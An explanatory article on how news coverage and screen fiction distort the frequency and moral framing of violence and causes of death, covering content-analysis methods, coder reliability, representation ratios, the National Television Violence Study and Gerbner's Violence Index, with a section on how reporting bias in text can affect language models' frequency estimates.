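# How fiction and news misrepresent human conduct, and what language models learn from them

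## Counting what stories and news show, and comparing it with life

The mix of human conduct shown in news and fiction differs, often widely, from that of ordinary life. Killings, arrests and rescues fill much of the space, while commuting, cooking and paying bills get little. Communication researchers have measured this gap since at least the late 1960s, when George Gerbner's Cultural Indicators project at the University of Pennsylvania began regularly counting violence on American television. These measurements now also matter for language models, the programs behind AI assistants, because the models learn from enormous amounts of text that include stories and news.

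Stories and news can shape what people believe about how common an act is and whether others find it acceptable. To study the first belief, researchers need to count how often the media show the act and compare that with a figure from real life. To study the second, they need to record how the media present the act. The count, the real-life figure and the record are all harder to get right than they look.

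### Content analysis

In content analysis, people called coders count defined features of media, such as acts, characters or outcomes, using fixed rules that different coders can apply with the same result.

*Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) describes a sample of every drama that the American networks broadcast in the evening and on weekend mornings during one week each year, usually in autumn. To test whether one week was enough, the project compared it with 365 programmes, picked one per day over roughly a year, and found no significant difference in the mix of networks, formats, types and tone. The National Television Violence Study, a large American project of the 1990s, assembled a composite week from programmes spread over nine months. *Violence on American Television* (Hwang, 2001), a thesis that reanalysed the study's third year of data, puts that year's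 sample at 3,212 programmes on 23 channels. Results from either project's sample apply to the channels and hours it covers and may not apply to others.

Next the researchers choose a unit, the thing they count. Suppose a detective in a warehouse points a gun at a smuggler and threatens to fire. The detective fires, and the wounded smuggler shoots back. In the confusion a stack of crates topples onto a night watchman.

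Coders can agree on what happens in the warehouse scene and still count one, two or three units of violence, depending on their rules. Gerbner's coders count violent episodes, and an episode lasts as long as the participants stay the same. The threat and the two shots therefore make one episode. The watchman is a new participant, so the falling crates make a second. Gerbner and colleagues include accidents because a scriptwriter put them there and they add to the picture of who gets hurt. In the National Television Violence Study, the smallest unit is the interaction, which consists of one perpetrator doing one type of act to one target. A change in any of these starts a new interaction, so the threat, the shot and the return shot would count as three. The crates would not count, because the study's definition of violence requires an intention to harm, although 1.9% of the acts that Hwang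 analysed were still labelled "accident". The study also counts whole violent scenes, and the warehouse would count as one.

Researchers write such rules into a codebook, which lists the variables and the values a coder may enter for each. *Portraying Power Dynamics* (2013), a study of 106 American prime-time programmes from autumn 2012, prints its codebook in full. The coder records the most severe violence each main character commits: 0 for none, 1 for violence that hurts and 2 for violence that kills. A character who beats up ten people and kills one therefore gets the same code as a character whose only violent act is a single killing. Every codebook leaves out details of this kind, and readers of the results need to know which ones.

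Finally, two or more coders work through the same material separately, and the researchers check how far they agree. The obvious measure, the percentage of matching codes, misleads. Imagine two bored coders who ignore the screen and each mark 5 scenes in 100 as violent, at random. They will still agree on about 90% of the scenes, simply because both will usually have entered "not violent". Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend a coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, that sets the coders' disagreement against the disagreement that chance would produce:

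$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when their codes have no statistical relation to the material. The two bored coders would score close to 0. Alpha can also treat near misses as smaller disagreements. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five people rate newspaper articles on a four-step scale, from making a political challenger look like a sure loser to making the challenger look like a likely winner. Most of their disagreements are a single step apart. Alpha is 0.76 if the calculation uses the order of the steps, and 0.48 if it treats them as unrelated labels.

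The 28 students who coded the programmes for *Portraying Power Dynamics* had a month of training. Their agreement was 0.97 on a character's sex, 0.91 on the number of violent actions, 0.74 on whether the story presents the violence as justified, and 0.63 on what violence a character suffers. The study accepted scores of 0.60 or higher, which is lenient given that Hayes and Krippendorff call their own 0.76 "modest". Coders also disagree about how to split a programme into units. In the National Television Violence Study's reliability tests, a median of 68% of coders came within 20% of the most common count of interactions. Even high agreement shows only that other people could repeat the count, because coders can apply a poor rule very consistently.

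### Why the unit and the comparison matter

The way violence is counted changes how a ten-minute cartoon with three fights compares with a two-hour film with six. The film has twice as many fights, but the cartoon has six times as many per hour, 18 against 3. A tally of programmes that contain any violence counts them equally.

Gerbner and colleagues compute all of these measures and combine them in a Violence Index:

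$$VI = \%P + 2\,(R/P) + 2\,(R/H) + \%V + \%K$$

Here %P is the percentage of programmes with violence, R/P and R/H are the numbers of violent episodes per programme and per hour, %V is the percentage of characters involved in violence, and %K is the percentage involved in killing. The formula doubles the two rates because they are small and would otherwise add little to the total. The index is useful for following television from year to year, but it has no real-life counterpart because no crime statistic adds up quantities like these.

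How researchers count acts or characters can also change their conclusions about who does what. In the 2012 programmes, 18% of the men and 18% of the women hurt someone without killing. Men made up 60% of the characters who did so, which could suggest a difference between the sexes, but they also made up 59% of all characters.

Comparing these counts with life requires a base rate, which is how often something happens in a stated population and period. The right base rate for screen killings is hard to determine. In the 2012 sample, 39 of the 360 main characters killed somebody. A murder rate is the number of killings per 100,000 residents per year, but a television plot may cover a day or a decade, and many characters in crime drama are detectives. Any single figure for how much television exaggerates killing therefore depends on the choice of denominator, and someone else could reasonably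 choose a different one.

Causes of death are easier to compare, because deaths and news coverage can both be expressed as shares of a total. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the causes of American deaths with the causes that three news outlets mention. The comparison still requires choices about method, and Acisu (2025), in the methods document of the same title, tried several alternatives. Counting only articles that mention a cause repeatedly often cut the number of articles by half or more. It reduced COVID-19's share most, because many articles mention the pandemic only in passing. Replacing the three outlets with a collection of over 200 changed the shares little. A large mismatch between coverage and deaths remained when Acisu used global deaths instead of American ones and included malaria and tuberculosis.

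Comparing studies is a bigger problem when they define causes of death differently. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* compares coverage with deaths from underlying causes such as tobacco and poor diet, while Our World in Data uses diseases. Heart disease gets little coverage relative to the number of deaths it causes. Yet poor diet, which contributes to heart disease, had the most mentions of any underlying cause in one of the two news databases that the study searched, and tobacco had the fewest. Results from the two databases did not fully match.

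### The representation ratio

Once both shares exist, one number can express the gap. Let q be a thing's share of media coverage and p its share of real events. The representation ratio is

$$r = \frac{q}{p}$$

A ratio above 1 means the media over-represent something, and a ratio below 1 means they under-represent it. For example, Our World in Data's ratio for homicide in the New York Times is 43.

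An invented town makes the arithmetic easy. Only three kinds of event happen there, and the local newspaper reports some of them.

| Event | Share of reports, q | Share of events, p | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assaults | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Thefts | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Returned wallets | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

Someone who has only the newspaper, but knows the ratios, can work back to the town. Divide each q by its r, then divide each result by the sum of the results, so that the shares add up to 1:

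$$p_i = \frac{q_i / r_i}{\sum_j q_j / r_j}$$

With the exact ratios, the divisions give 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, which already add up to 1. Rescaling is needed when the reader knows the ratios only relative to one another, for example, that an assault is 25 times as likely as a returned wallet to get into the paper, and a theft 5 times as likely. Dividing by 25, 5 and 1 gives 0.02, 0.08 and 0.10, which add up to 0.20. Dividing each of these by 0.20 gives 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50 again.

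The method needs a ratio for every category. If the reader has no figure for returned wallets and guesses 10 where the truth is 1, the third quotient becomes 0.01. The estimate for assaults then rises from 10% to 18%, and the estimate for wallets falls from 50% to 9%, so an error in the ratio for even a mundane category distorts the estimates for all the others. A reader with exact ratios for all categories but one could work out the last by subtraction, but relative ratios do not allow this. The method also cannot recover the frequency of events that the newspaper never reports, because their q and r are both zero. Nobody has measured r for most everyday conduct.

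Ratios also depend on the list of categories. Our World in Data calculates each share out of the total for 15 selected causes, which cover 76% of American deaths. A longer list would multiply every ratio by the same factor, which could move some ratios from above 1 to below it, or the reverse, but would not change the order of the causes. Overlapping categories are a more serious problem. The first version of the article also counted drug overdoses under accidents, and Our World in Data had to correct the shares.

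A ratio also doesn't show how large the quantities it compares are. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* makes this point about health news, using the example of a report that ibuprofen raises the risk of a heart attack by 100%. Without the starting risk, a reader can't tell whether doubling it is alarming or negligible. Similarly, an act can have a representation ratio of 5 whether it makes up 10% of real events or 0.001%.

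### Showing an act and approving of it

Beliefs about what people commonly do are called descriptive norms, and beliefs about what people approve or condemn are called injunctive norms. The two can easily differ. For example, someone may think that most drivers speed and that most people disapprove of speeding. Representation ratios are relevant only to descriptive norms. A newspaper that reports every murder with horror may lead readers to overestimate how common murder is without making it seem more acceptable. A thriller with a single torture scene adds little to the count, but it may present the torture as what a decent person had to do.

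Depicting an act is different from endorsing it, and a codebook can record the two separately. The one in *Portraying Power Dynamics* has a field for whether a character commits violence, and others for whether the writers portray it as justified, whether they portray it as immoral, whether it brings reward or punishment, and whether the character shows remorse. A story can portray violence as neither justified nor immoral. Coders marked violence as justified for 50 of the 108 violent characters and as immoral for 41, so at least 17 had neither mark.

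Gerbner and colleagues accept that fighting injustice differs from committing it, but they argue that viewers learn about power from the overall pattern of who hurts whom, whatever the motives in a given plot. That argument is defensible in a study of fear and vulnerability, but much less so in a study of what viewers come to think is permissible, because a violent rescue and a murder would count the same.

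The choice of unit also affects how endorsement is measured. Suppose a murderer goes free through nine scenes and is in handcuffs in the tenth. A coder who works scene by scene will record most of the violence as unpunished, while a coder who judges the programme as a whole will record punishment. Both codes describe how the story treats the act, and viewers may still judge the act differently.

### Why the unusual gets told, and what a language model makes of it

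Editors have a reason to prefer rare events. Our World in Data points out that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. A rare death comes with a name and a story, readers click on it, and news organisations need the clicks. According to Gerbner and colleagues, scriptwriters use violence to attract attention, create tension and quickly establish who is strong and who is weak. Ordinary writers also select what to mention. Rudinger (2017), in the lecture slides *Bias in Text*, traces this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say no more than the listener needs. People mention that a pencil is blue but not that it is yellow, because they expect pencils to be yellow. The result is reporting bias, a gap between how often people write about things and how often those things happen.

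Developers build a language model from such writing in two stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model receives passages from a corpus, the body of text the developers have collected. At each point in a passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After a vast number of adjustments, the developers have a base model, which continues any text it receives in the manner of the corpus. In the second stage, post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, on judgements of which of two answers is better, and on rewards for success at tasks such as writing code that works. Post-training changes how the model responds, but it need not include any check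 on the model's estimates of how often things happen.

Predicting text well and estimating how often events occur are different tasks. A perfect predictor trained only on the invented town's newspaper would give the next report a 50% chance of being about an assault, which is correct for the newspaper but off by a factor of five for the town. Rudinger describes a real case, an older system that gathered facts by counting statements in text. It found 107 pieces of evidence that the earth goes round the sun and 50 that the sun goes round the earth, and those counts clearly shouldn't be read as odds. A corpus does hold better evidence than raw counts, however. It may include crime tables and textbooks, and what writers choose to mention can hint at what they leave out. "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only because trees usually have them, so a model that picks up on such hints could,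 in principle, learn that trees have branches even if no text says so.

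## Causes of death in the news and in mortality records

For the Our World in Data comparison, which appeared in October 2025, Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu used official records that give one main cause for every American death in 2023. They took the twelve leading causes and added drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism, which kill fewer people but get a lot of attention. The 15 causes account for about 75% of that year's deaths. (The article gives 76%, from a total that still counts some overdoses twice.)

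The coverage figures are based on counts of articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and on the Fox News website that mention a cause more than once. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage and caused less than 1% of the deaths.

### Working out the ratios

The data files from Our World in Data make it possible to redo the arithmetic. Heart disease killed 680,981 of the 2,308,565 people who died of the 15 causes, or 29.5%. In the New York Times, 436 of 15,421 mentions concerned heart disease, or 2.83%. Homicide caused 0.97% of the deaths and got 41.9% of the mentions. The ratios are therefore

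$$r_{\text{heart disease}} = \frac{0.0283}{0.295} \approx 0.10 \qquad r_{\text{homicide}} = \frac{0.419}{0.0097} \approx 43$$

Dividing the second ratio by the first shows that homicide got about 450 times as much coverage per death as heart disease. Adding more causes to the list would change the two ratios but not this figure.

The same calculation for nine of the causes gives:

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of New York Times mentions | r, New York Times | r, Washington Post | r, Fox News |
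|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29.5% | 2.8% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Cancer | 26.6% | 4.1% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Stroke | 7.0% | 0.8% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| COVID-19 | 2.2% | 5.3% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Suicide | 2.1% | 3.8% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Drug overdose | 1.8% | 7.5% | 4.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
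| Homicide | 0.97% | 41.9% | 43 | 47 | 54 |

The table omits terrorism because its ratio is unstable. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023 and received 18.2% of the New York Times mentions. The article says it was over-represented by a factor of more than 18,000, but that figure comes from rounding terrorism's share of deaths up to 0.001% before dividing. The unrounded share is about 0.0007%, which gives a ratio of about 26,000. Neither number deserves much weight, because one more attack that killed 144 people would have cut the ratio by nine-tenths if coverage had stayed the same. An earlier version of the comparison, described in Owen (2019), used figures that a student had collected from the New York Times and the Guardian. In that version, homicide was over-represented by a factor of 31 and terrorism by a factor of 3,900. The homicide ratios from the two versions are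 fairly close, but the published terrorism ratios differ by a factor of almost five.

A ratio of 1 isn't possible for terrorism, because sixteen deaths would correspond to about a tenth of one New York Times article per year.

The three outlets cover much the same causes of death, whatever their politics. Fox News gives more space to homicide than the New York Times does (52% against 42%) and less to terrorism (11% against 18%). Together, the two causes make up 60% of coverage in the New York Times, 58% in the Washington Post and 63% at Fox News. The New York Times would have to move 14% of its mentions to other causes to match Fox News, and 71% to match the actual share of deaths from each cause.

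### Coverage over time

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found the same imbalance in a 1979 study of two newspapers, the Register Guard and the Standard Times. They went through six months of issues from 1975 and, according to *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (Casolino, 2020), looked at how often each cause of death came up, how many deaths the newspapers reported and how much space the articles took. Relative to the number of deaths, the newspapers gave too little coverage to every form of disease and too much to violent and catastrophic events.

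Seenthis' *Charting Death* quotes their result that there were about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, and that the homicide articles were more than twice as long as those on deaths from diseases and accidents. According to the same quotation, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, which looks like a mistake. In 2023 the ten diseases on the Our World in Data list killed about 90 times as many people as homicide did, and homicide was more common in 1975 than in 2023. The article counts are more believable. The pattern was similar in 2023, when the New York Times mentioned homicide 2.2 times as often as the ten diseases combined, though this figure comes from a keyword search with different rules.

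In *Death in the news*, Isch describes a 2025 study that examined whether coverage rises and falls with deaths, which snapshots like these can't show. The study used monthly American death counts for 14 risks from 1999 to 2020 and drew on 823,406 articles, according to Gardiner and Allan in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism.

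Changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. If that is a share of variance, as such figures usually are, the correlation is about 0.14. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease changed roughly in line with deaths from it, but coverage of cancer did not. The relationship may be weak partly because chronic diseases change little from month to month. Still, the amount of coverage is a poor guide to whether a danger is growing.

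Isch also labelled about 100 articles per risk, 1,540 in all, by the kind of prevention they discuss. Articles about homicide and other sensational risks often discuss policies, such as gun laws and policing, while those about chronic illness tend to discuss what individuals can do, such as losing weight. Coverage of sensational risks also uses more negative and threatening language. So the coverage affects who readers think should prevent each kind of death, as well as how common they think it is.

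### What the searches count

An article about homicide can't be counted as one killing, because one murder can lead to reports on the discovery of the body, the arrest, the trial and the sentence, and a single article may cover a month of shootings. The ratio of 43 measures attention, and it doesn't mean that the New York Times reports 43 killings for each real one. The newspaper had 6,469 homicide mentions in a year with about 22,400 American homicides.

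The searches also return articles in which nobody dies. According to Acisu's list of search terms, an article can count towards homicide if it contains "assault" within 1,000 words of "crime". A report on a sexual assault trial would often qualify, as would a report from a foreign war that uses both "kill" and "killing".

Foreign events are probably the largest problem. The deaths are all American, but the searches also return articles about other countries, and Acisu deliberately keeps articles about terrorism in conflicts on the grounds that they raise awareness of the danger. Casolino found that among New York Times articles containing "killed" and an identifiable location, reports from abroad have outnumbered domestic ones since the Second World War. The choice of year also matters, because Hamas attacked Israel and took hostages in October 2023, and "hostage" is one of the search terms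 for terrorism. Much of the 18% is probably about that attack and the war that followed, neither of which is reflected in the 16 American deaths.

The ratio of 4.2 for drug overdoses is too high by an unknown amount, because the search terms are broader than the definition used to count deaths. The deaths come from a single official code, for accidental poisoning with narcotics and hallucinogens, whereas the search terms include "addiction" and "drug use".

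Errors of this kind make the exact homicide ratio of 43 uncertain, but they are very unlikely to reverse the direction of the imbalance. If half of the 6,469 New York Times articles were really about foreign wars, or about assaults that killed nobody, removing them would lower homicide's share of mentions from 42% to 27%, and the ratio from 43 to 27. If nine in ten were irrelevant, the ratio would still be about 7. It would fall to 1 only if all but 88 of the articles were removed. Heart disease's share of mentions is low partly because there is so much coverage of homicide and terrorism, but excluding both causes from the deaths and the mentions raises its ratio only from 0.10 to 0.24, still far below 1.

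*Online media reporting of global mortality rates and causes*, a 2025 preprint, adds up the deaths given in online news reports and compares the totals with official annual figures. With this method, a report on a thousand deaths would count for more than a report on one, although researchers would still have to avoid counting the same deaths more than once when several outlets report them.

### Which crimes and which people

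Homicide's share of news coverage is far larger than its share of deaths, but most individual homicides get little or no coverage. Sorenson, Manz and Berk (1998), in *News media coverage and the epidemiology of homicide*, compared 2,782 stories in the Los Angeles Times with the 9,442 homicides in Los Angeles County from 1990 to 1994. Even if each story had covered a different homicide, about 70% of the homicides would have had no story of their own.

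With that much left out, editors' choices largely determine what readers learn about who kills whom. Taylor, in *The nature of newspaper coverage of homicide*, notes that earlier research found newspapers more likely to cover some homicides, such as those by strangers, than others. Suppose that strangers commit 20% of the killings in a city, and that the local newspaper reports half of those but only a quarter of the rest. Strangers will then account for a third of the killings in the newspaper, even though every report is accurate.

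The mix of offences in the news also differs from the mix in police records. *Advancing urban management* (2025) compared Chicago news reports with the city's published crime data. Robbery, homicide and assault got more than their share of coverage, and criminal damage and battery got less. Some of this difference may come from vocabulary. In Illinois law, assault is an act that makes someone expect to be hit, and hitting them is battery, but journalists commonly call both assault.

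Comparisons of people need even more care because the result depends on which population supplies the base rate. *Examining disparities in harmful reporting on community firearm violence*, a 2026 study, analyzed 303 Philadelphia television news clips about 394 people with gunshot injuries and took the victims' details from police records. About 83% of the victims were Black and 84% were male, and their median age was 25. Around 40% were in fatal shootings and 14% in mass shootings.

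Black people have a larger share of these news clips than of Philadelphia's population. To find out whether editors select victims by race, however, the clips should be compared with everyone shot in the city during the same period. By that standard, the 83% could be too high, too low or about right, and so could the 40% in fatal shootings. The comparison with the city's population is more useful for studying what viewers might come to associate with Black Philadelphians, since viewers see the clips but not the police records.

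Casolino's figures for Italy raise the same issue. In three major newspapers, reports in which one woman died were about a third as common as reports in which one man died, which Casolino calls gender bias. This counts as bias under the representation ratio only if women make up more than a quarter of the people who die in the ways the newspapers cover.

### Frequency and importance

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability and risk, objects in general to comparing news coverage with deaths. UnHerd's *In praise of media scare stories* (2019) reports that Taleb attacked the earlier Our World in Data comparison as the work of "naive empiricists", who judge how much a danger matters by how often it has happened lately.

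The objection depends on a difference between two kinds of hazard. One fall from a ladder doesn't cause another, so next year's total will be close to this year's. In an epidemic, each infection can cause several more, and a single outbreak can kill more people than all the outbreaks of the previous decades combined. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when rare, enormous events make up much of the total. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, argue that it makes no sense to compare deaths from fat-tailed hazards with deaths from car accidents, heart attacks or ladders.

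An example with invented numbers shows why. One hazard kills 100 people every year. Another has a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. The second kills 1,000 people a year on average, ten times as many as the first, but there is a 90% chance that a given decade of records will show no deaths from it. Real records can also understate the average. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) estimates that the average death toll of armed conflicts is 3.3 to 3.8 times the plain average of the historical record once unseen extremes are allowed for. *Black Swans*, by naimisha_forest, quotes a draft in which Taleb prefers to compare hazards by picking a large number, such as 100,000, and asking which hazard is more likely to kill more people than that.

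Taleb adds that vigilance is one reason terrorism kills so few people. Ritchie made a related point about the earlier comparison, in a passage that Owen quotes. Reading about cancer symptoms may send someone to a doctor in time, so attention to a cause of death can reduce deaths from it. We should therefore expect some mismatch between news coverage and mortality records.

These are good reasons not to treat a ratio of 1 as the goal, and Ritchie, Acisu and Mathieu don't. They write that a newspaper that constantly covered heart disease and kidney failure would be boring and would soon go out of business. They worry instead that readers may judge how often things happen by how much coverage they get. Someone can believe that terrorism deserves far more attention than 16 deaths would suggest and still be wrong about the number of deaths. However, Becker (2024) reports that the psychologist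 Thorsten Pachur concluded from a re-analysis that distorted reporting need not distort people's perception of risk.

Fat tails also explain news coverage poorly. They might justify some of the attention to terrorism, but homicide gets more than twice as much in the New York Times, and most homicides are separate acts that don't multiply as infections do. UnHerd's reply is that crime can get out of control and damage a whole city or country. That does happen, but it is a much weaker example of a fat tail than a pandemic. If editors allocated space by hazards' worst outcomes, influenza should be near the top, but its ratio in the New York Times is 0.8.

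## Violence on television and in film

Unlike news editors, scriptwriters invent the events they show and decide whether a victim suffers and whether a culprit gets caught. A useful count of screen violence therefore has to record consequences as well as frequency. The largest attempt to do both is the National Television Violence Study, which sampled American television from 1994 to 1997 and published its last report in 1998.

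### The National Television Violence Study

Researchers at four universities carried out the National Television Violence Study with a $3.3 million grant from the cable industry's trade association, according to the UCSB Department of Communication's *UCSB Researchers Help Change the Way Television Violence is Viewed*. *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997) describes a first sample of 2,693 programmes, or about 2,500 hours, drawn at random over 20 weeks from 23 channels between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m. The channels included the broadcast networks, Nickelodeon, MTV and HBO. A full week of all 23 channels during those hours would come to 2,737 hours, so the sample was nearly as large as a complete week of television, but spread out so that no single unusual week could distort it.

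Agreeing on a definition of violence was the hardest part of the work. The researchers settled on physical force, or a credible threat of it, intended to physically harm a living being. Coders also counted some cases where viewers see only the result, such as a body. They didn't count insults, storms, or a man smashing up an empty car.

For each interaction between a perpetrator and a target, coders noted the motive, the weapon, and the pain and injury on screen. For each scene, they noted blood, humour, rewards and punishments. For the whole programme, they noted whether anyone suffered long-term consequences and whether it had an anti-violence theme. A programme had such a theme if it offered alternatives to violence, if its main characters repeatedly discussed the harm violence does, if it emphasised the suffering, or if punishments clearly outweighed rewards throughout. The film *South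 Central* had an anti-violence theme despite its many violent acts.

The National Television Violence Study found violence in 60% of about 10,000 programmes over three years, according to *The Effects of Television Violence on Children* (Kunkel, 2007), testimony to a US Senate committee by one of the study's leaders. The first-year figure was about 57%, according to a press report that Sikh Heritage Education republished. *National Television Violence Study 2* (1998) reported little change, and Hwang gives 61% for the third year.

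Kunkel called the overall picture remarkably stable, but the evening hours changed more. Gladstone (1998), in *Tv Violence*, reported that half of the programmes in the October 1994 sample contained violence, compared with two thirds of the prime-time network and cable programmes in June 1997. Kunkel gave an average of 6,000 violent interactions a week for the 23 channels, but Hwang found 11,931 in the third year's composite week, even after leaving out perpetrators who were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Kunkel's figure may refer to scenes.

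Broadcasters disputed the findings. They pointed to a rival project at the University of California, Los Angeles, paid for by the broadcast networks, which found most graphic violence on cable (Walsh, 1998, *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows*). The UCLA researchers watched nearly 3,000 hours of the 1994–95 season and judged the networks generally responsible (Los Angeles Times, 1995, *TV Networks' Handling of Violence Praised by Study*). Only 10 of 121 prime-time series raised frequent concerns.

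The two projects' findings conflict less than they seem to, because one measured whether a programme contained any violence and the other assessed whether the violence was a problem. The cable industry's funding doesn't seem to have biased the results in cable's favour, since in the first year 85% of programmes on premium cable channels contained violence, against 44% on the broadcast networks.

The study's best-known results concern consequences, and they use three different denominators:

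| Result | Share | Out of all |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator goes unpunished | 73% | violent scenes |
| No blood or gore | 86% | violent scenes |
| Victim shows no pain | 58% | violent interactions, without threats |
| Victim shows no harm | 47% | violent interactions, without threats |
| Long-term consequences appear | 16% | violent programmes |
| Anti-violence theme | 4% | violent programmes |

These figures agree well with other accounts of the study. The UCSB newsletter also gives 73%, and it reports that 84% of violent programmes show no long-term consequences, which matches the 16% in the table that do. Kunkel's statement that fewer than half of violent scenes include immediate pain is consistent with the 58%. For harm, Hwang's third-year results range from 32% of bad characters' acts in prime time to 56% in children's programmes, so 47% for all of television is plausible.

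Violence that causes no harm isn't always unrealistic, because some punches miss. Coders therefore estimated how badly each act would have injured an average-sized person in real life, and the researchers compared this with the injury shown on screen. The injury shown was unrealistically mild in about 40% of interactions. This figure is better evidence that television sanitises violence than the 47% or 58% figures.

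The 16% is also easy to misread because it counts programmes rather than violent acts. A grim two-hour film counts as one programme, just like a short cartoon, though it may contain many more violent acts. Hwang's figures, which come from a different sample, imply that about 46% of prime-time violent acts by clearly good or clearly bad characters were in programmes that showed long-term harm.

### What "unpunished" means

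The 73% figure depends heavily on where a scene ends, though it suggests a world in which perpetrators face no consequences for violence. According to Hwang, coders recorded a punishment if the perpetrator expressed regret, if another character expressed disapproval, if someone took non-violent action such as an arrest, or if a third party used violence to stop the attack. A victim hitting back didn't count. These criteria are easy to meet, since another character saying "you shouldn't have done that" is enough. However, the punishment has to occur within the scene, which ends at the first significant break in the violence, so an arrest the next morning isn't counted.

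The finding that 73% of violent scenes go unpunished does not alone show how often offenders escape punishment by the end of a programme. If every violent programme had four violent scenes and the police always caught the culprit in the last one, coders would record 75% of scenes as unpunished, slightly more than the real figure.

The codes for whole programmes are more informative than the codes for scenes. According to the UCSB newsletter, bad characters had received some punishment by the end of the programme 62% of the time, compared with 15% for good characters. Using the scene codes, Hwang found no notable difference in rewards or punishments between good and bad perpetrators.

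The two ways of coding therefore support different moral readings. Scene by scene, violence seems to have few consequences for anyone, but over a whole programme villains are usually punished for it and good characters mostly are not. The second pattern is partly defensible, because 57% of good characters' violent acts were meant to protect life, against 6% of bad characters' acts, and few people would want to see a rescuer punished. But over a third of good characters' violent acts had no justification in the story. Heroes can also be more violent than villains. *Violence Depicted in Superhero-Based Films Stratified by Protagonist/Antagonist and Gender* (Muller, Moroco and colleagues, 2020) counted 22.7 violent acts an hour by protagonists and 17.5 by antagonists in ten superhero films from 2015 and 2016.

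Which reading fits a viewer depends partly on whether the viewer stays to the end, since a child who wanders off after the second scene doesn't see the arrest. It also depends on the perpetrator's age. Wilson, Colvin and Smith (2002) found in *Engaging in violence on American television* that child perpetrators were less likely than adults to face punishment, and that their victims suffered fewer negative consequences.

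Hollywood's old production code addressed the moral treatment of crime. The UCLA Center for Communication Policy reproduces parts of it in a history of concern about screen violence. The code allowed murder on screen but banned presenting revenge in modern times as justified, and one of its stated aims was to stop films from making criminals seem heroic. Film-makers could have followed that rule and met that aim while still showing a very large number of killings.

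### Gerbner's Violence Index

The older Violence Profiles, the annual reports of Gerbner's project, grew out of work for a presidential commission on violence in the late 1960s. Besides the Violence Index, they cover the setting of the violence, the risks to different kinds of characters, and the effect of heavy viewing on people's beliefs about the world, called cultivation.

Gerbner's definition covers accidents, and force against oneself as well as against others. Gerbner and colleagues report these values for the index, which combines how common violence is in programmes with how many characters it involves:

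| Time slot | 1978 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, 8 to 9 p.m. | 116 | 156 |
| Evening, 9 to 11 p.m. | 180 | 150 |
| Weekend daytime (children's programmes) | 249 | 210 |
| All programmes | 183 | 174 |

The total fell slightly in 1979 and ended close to its 13-year average of 178. Yet violence rose sharply in the early evening, previously a relatively violence-free "family hour", and fell in the other two time slots. A single index can hide such changes. It can also hide a change in severity, because a rise of ten percentage points in the share of characters involved in killing would cancel out a fall of ten points in the share involved in any violence.

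Children's programmes got by far the highest scores, which helps explain the complaint that the index counts slapstick. A slapstick cartoon can score more per hour than a murder mystery. Hwang objects more broadly that earlier studies of television violence used definitions loose enough to include natural disasters, which probably inflated their estimates.

The National Television Violence Study's definition largely excludes accidents and disasters but includes slapstick. Hwang's figures for clearly good and clearly bad perpetrators add up to about 9 violent acts an hour in children's programmes, twice the rate for television as a whole. The coders recorded humour separately. Slightly more than 40% of the violent acts occurred in humorous scenes, so more than half remain if comic violence is excluded.

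The broader definition also seems to make little difference to the share of programmes with any violence. Gerbner's team found violence in 72% of prime-time programmes between 1967 and 1985. *Prime-time television*, by Smith, Nathanson and Wilson, used the narrower definition and found violence in roughly two thirds of programmes, whatever the time of day. The comparison is imperfect because the channels and decades differ, but it suggests that most programmes with a violent accident also contained deliberate violence.

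### Characters and crime rates

Neither project's definition matches a legal offence, which makes it hard to compare their results with crime rates. A study by Diefenbach of 168 hours of prime-time television from September 1994 comes closer because it counted murder, rape, robbery and serious assault. About 3.3% of the characters committed at least one of these crimes. The American rate for the same offences was below 1.5% over a whole year.

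The size of the exaggeration depends on how much of a character's life an episode covers. If it covers a year, television's rate was a little over twice the real one. If it covers a week, the real rate for comparison is 1.5% divided by 52, or about 0.03%, and television's rate was more than 100 times that. Both ratios are approximate because crime rates count offences, while Diefenbach counted offenders.

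Characters in crime dramas are also victims of violence far more often than real people are. In a sample of American crime dramas from 2010 to 2013, 31% of characters were victims of violence. In each of those years, the National Crime Victimization Survey, a large federal household survey, recorded fewer than 30 violent crimes for every 1,000 people aged 12 or over. Much of this gap comes from the genre, since a story about a murder investigation requires a victim.

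Film and television can greatly exaggerate how common violence is and still be realistic about who commits it and who suffers it. In *Through The Looking Glass*, Gent compared 1,396 plot summaries of American films from 1973 to 2011 with official crime statistics. In both, men were almost four times as likely as women to commit violence and almost five times as likely to be victims, and firearms were the most common weapon.

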